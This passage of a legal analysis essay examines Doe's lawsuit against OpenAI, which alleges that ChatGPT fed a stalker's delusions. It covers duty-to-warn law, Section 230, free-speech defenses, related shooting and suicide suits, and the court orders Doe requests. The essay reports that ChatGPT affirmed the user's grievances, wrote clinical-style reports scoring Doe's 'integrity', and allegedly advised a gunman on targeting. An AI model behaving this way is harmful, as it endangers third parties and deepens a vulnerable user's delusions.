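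Doe's lawyers respond that a ban could have weakened the delusion the user had built up over months, because a new account might not have had his saved conversations or ChatGPT's memory of him. This is plausible, although he had copies of many of his files and could have uploaded them again. The lawyers also argue that the reinstatement itself "emboldened" him by confirming his belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong. This is harder to prove, because he was grandiose before the ban and also reacted angrily to losing access.

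The threats are the most serious part of Doe's case and the hardest to connect to the account, because only the encoded message of 31 December allegedly involved ChatGPT directly. To link the other threats to OpenAI, Doe has to show that ChatGPT kept reinforcing the user's anger at her between September and January.

The chat logs could settle much of this. The reinstatement probably did substantial harm if he made dozens of new reports about her that autumn, but probably little if he wrote almost entirely about breathing.

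In November 2025, OpenAI told a California court that a "full reading" of Adam Raine's chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. In Doe's case, OpenAI will presumably use the user's chat logs the same way, looking for signs that he was ill or hostile to her before he relied on ChatGPT, and for answers that contradicted him.

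### The kind of harm Doe suffered

Doe claims severe emotional distress and harm to her reputation and professional life, but she does not claim that the user physically injured her. Eugene Volokh thinks the lack of a physical injury claim is a serious weakness. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), he writes that product liability claims generally require physical injury to a person or property, and that courts allow negligence claims for distress alone only in a narrow range of cases.

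The negligence claim may have a way around this. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), neighbors of a landfill sued over their fear of getting cancer from toxic waste. The California Supreme Court said that a person can sometimes recover for distress without a physical injury, but that the defendant's breach must normally have threatened one. Doe can argue that leaving a stalker with a tool he used against her threatened physical injury, especially once he mentioned her legs. That argument is stronger for the winter of 2025 than for the reports, which mainly threatened her reputation.

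Volokh suggests a defamation claim, which Doe's lawyers left out. If ChatGPT wrote false and damaging things about her, she might recover damages from OpenAI for distress without physical injury. A statement to one person can be enough, so ChatGPT's answers to the user might count. OpenAI might also be responsible for his forwarding them if it should have foreseen that he would. It is less clear that the reports contain false statements of fact. "Lied" might qualify, but a score of 26% for integrity looks more like an opinion. California also gives people only one year to sue for defamation, so by December 2026 Doe would probably have to persuade a judge to treat a new claim over the 2025 reports as part of her original suit.

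### Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn

The best-known American case on warning potential victims is also from California. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them. The legislature later narrowed therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

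Doe's lawyers do not cite *Tarasoff* in the complaint or the application for the emergency order, perhaps because OpenAI is so unlike a therapist. A therapist is trained to judge whether patients are dangerous and sees a limited number of them in person, while OpenAI uses software to scan messages from hundreds of millions of strangers, many of whom are joking or writing fiction. OpenAI also can't be said to have "known" everything its customers typed, because no person there read most of it.

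The difference shrinks once a person at OpenAI has reviewed a particular account. It might shrink further if Doe's lawyers prove that ChatGPT acted as the user's "de facto psychologist and therapist," as they allege in the unfair competition claim, because OpenAI would then find it awkward to deny having a therapist's responsibilities. But even a therapist might not have been liable here, because no public document shows that the user told ChatGPT before January that he would hurt Doe, unless the encoded message counts.

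Most of Doe's failure-to-warn claims are about OpenAI's failure to tell the public that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions. Her lawyers come closest to a *Tarasoff* claim in paragraph 134, where they fault OpenAI for giving no "corrective warning" after the flag and after her Notice. They don't say whom it should have warned. A basic warning would have told Doe little she didn't already know. A general notice about delusions would probably not have helped either, since the user had already dismissed Doe's advice to see a professional.

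The Tumbler Ridge suits will be a better test of whether a flag can create a duty to warn. Seven families sued in April 2026, arguing that OpenAI was negligent because it didn't report an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning," according to Michigan Public (2026). In September, people who were present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes these as accusing executives of protecting the company's image. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs include families of people who died, so not all of them face Doe's problem of purely emotional harm. But OpenAI never restored the flagged account, so a ruling for them would not settle whether restoring an account can be negligent.

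In *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, is suing over his suicide. On 13 April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the suit while a state court dealt with the mother's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he reasoned that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between suicide and violence against others. The ruling was procedural, but OpenAI could use the same reasoning against Doe by arguing that suspecting a user over weapons didn't mean it knew about stalking.

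### OpenAI's likely defenses

OpenAI has not publicly answered Doe's complaint, so its arguments elsewhere are the best guide to what it will say. The most useful come from a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman on ammunition and on when and where he would find the most victims, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. The widow of one victim argues that ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* lists negligent entrustment among her claims.

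OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument about duty would apply to Doe's case almost unchanged. The argument about knowledge would be reasonably strong for August but weak after 13 November, because Doe had by then told OpenAI what was happening.

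OpenAI might also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. The most worrying precedent for Doe is *Herrick v. Grindr*. In that case, a man's ex-boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and sent hundreds of strangers to find him. The man complained repeatedly, but Grindr did little. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claims, including those about the app's design.

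The ex-boyfriend wrote the Grindr profiles, whereas ChatGPT wrote the reports about Doe. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework" for OpenAI's product, according to Semafor. OpenAI could still argue that the user supplied the accusations and sent out the reports himself. Judge Conway did not directly address the issue in *Garcia*.

California judges have also become less receptive to the Section 230 defense. In the litigation over social media addiction, *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) explains that the negligence claim survived because several of the plaintiffs' theories fell outside Section 230. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a state judge rejected the defense again in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta and Google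 had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube. Tauler thinks Doe's lawyers are "cribbing" from those cases. That may be sensible, but it helps them much more with claims about GPT-4o's design than with claims about an employee's decision on one account.

The free-speech defense is probably stronger. Volokh lists many cases in which courts refused to hold publishers and broadcasters liable for what their audiences did, including two from California. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), young people sexually attacked a child after some of them watched a similar scene on television. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a 19-year-old shot himself after listening to the song "Suicide Solution." Judges worried that if jurors could weigh the costs and benefits of speech after a tragedy, publishers would suppress anything that might lead to a lawsuit. Volokh argues that the same principles should cover AI output,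 mainly to protect the people who want to read it.

Those broadcasters, however, had no way of knowing which viewer would do something terrible. By mid-November, OpenAI had the names of the user and his victim. Doe can also argue that she objects to OpenAI's decision to keep serving him, not to any idea ChatGPT expressed. That argument is limited, because the documents ChatGPT wrote for him are a large part of her injury.

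Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it does, as the Daily Journal reported. She left room to change her mind, but the parties reached a settlement first. The issue has now come up in the Florida State case, where the widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). More rulings are likely, since eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, partly over claims that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and delusions, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

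### The changes Doe wants

Besides damages, Doe wants a permanent court order with nine parts. The ones below bear most directly on what happened to her.

| Requested change | Would it have altered the alleged events? | Cost to wrongly banned users |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical-style reports about identifiable people | Yes, from the spring of 2025, if ChatGPT reliably refused to write them | None, though other users would lose some harmless uses |
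| Effective ways to restrict or suspend dangerous users | Little in August, when OpenAI had already banned him | More bans for people who merely seem unstable |
| Prompt review of credible reports of stalking or threats | Probably, from mid-November | Small, if reviewers check the account before acting |
| No reversal of a flag without documented review and justification | Only if the August review was careless or automatic | Slower reinstatement, and possibly fewer successful appeals |
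| Independent monitoring and audits | Unlikely, unless an auditor had already found a pattern of careless reversals | None, and audits could expose wrongful bans too |

The request about flags responds most directly to the reinstatement. In the body of the complaint, Doe's lawyers ask OpenAI to "preserve and act on" earlier flags, which, read literally, would require it to act on false ones too. They word the request better at the end, asking that flags not be disregarded or reversed "without documented review and justification," which would let OpenAI correct its mistakes as long as it explains them.

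If the flag on the user's account was a false positive, this rule would have changed almost nothing in August, because the reviewer would have noted that the messages were about sleep apnea and restored the account anyway. If the reviewer was about to lift the ban without reading anything, having to write down a reason might have prompted a proper review. If OpenAI reversed the ban automatically, the rule would have required a person to review the decision.

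The note might have mattered more in November. An employee checking Doe's report could have read why OpenAI lifted the ban, seen that nobody had considered harassment, and checked the account for it. But this would have helped only if someone checked the account, so the rule on reversals would do little for a person in Doe's position without the rule on victims' reports.

Writing the notes would not be expensive. OpenAI doesn't publish how many bans it reverses, but Anthropic reversed 42,000 in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, that many notes would take 7,000 hours, or about seven people working full time for six months. The greater burden would fall on innocent users, who would wait longer to get their accounts back, particularly after a technical fault that wrongly closed thousands at once. A court could shorten that wait by letting OpenAI write a single justification for a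 whole batch, as long as OpenAI first set aside any account that had its own serious flag.

Requiring reviewers to justify reversals but not refusals would also give them an incentive to refuse. More harmless people would then stay locked out, and OpenAI already tells many of them very little about what they did wrong. Requiring written reasons for refusals too would remove that incentive. It would also have left a record of why OpenAI refused the user's appeal on 28 August. At present, both that refusal and the reversal the next day are unexplained.
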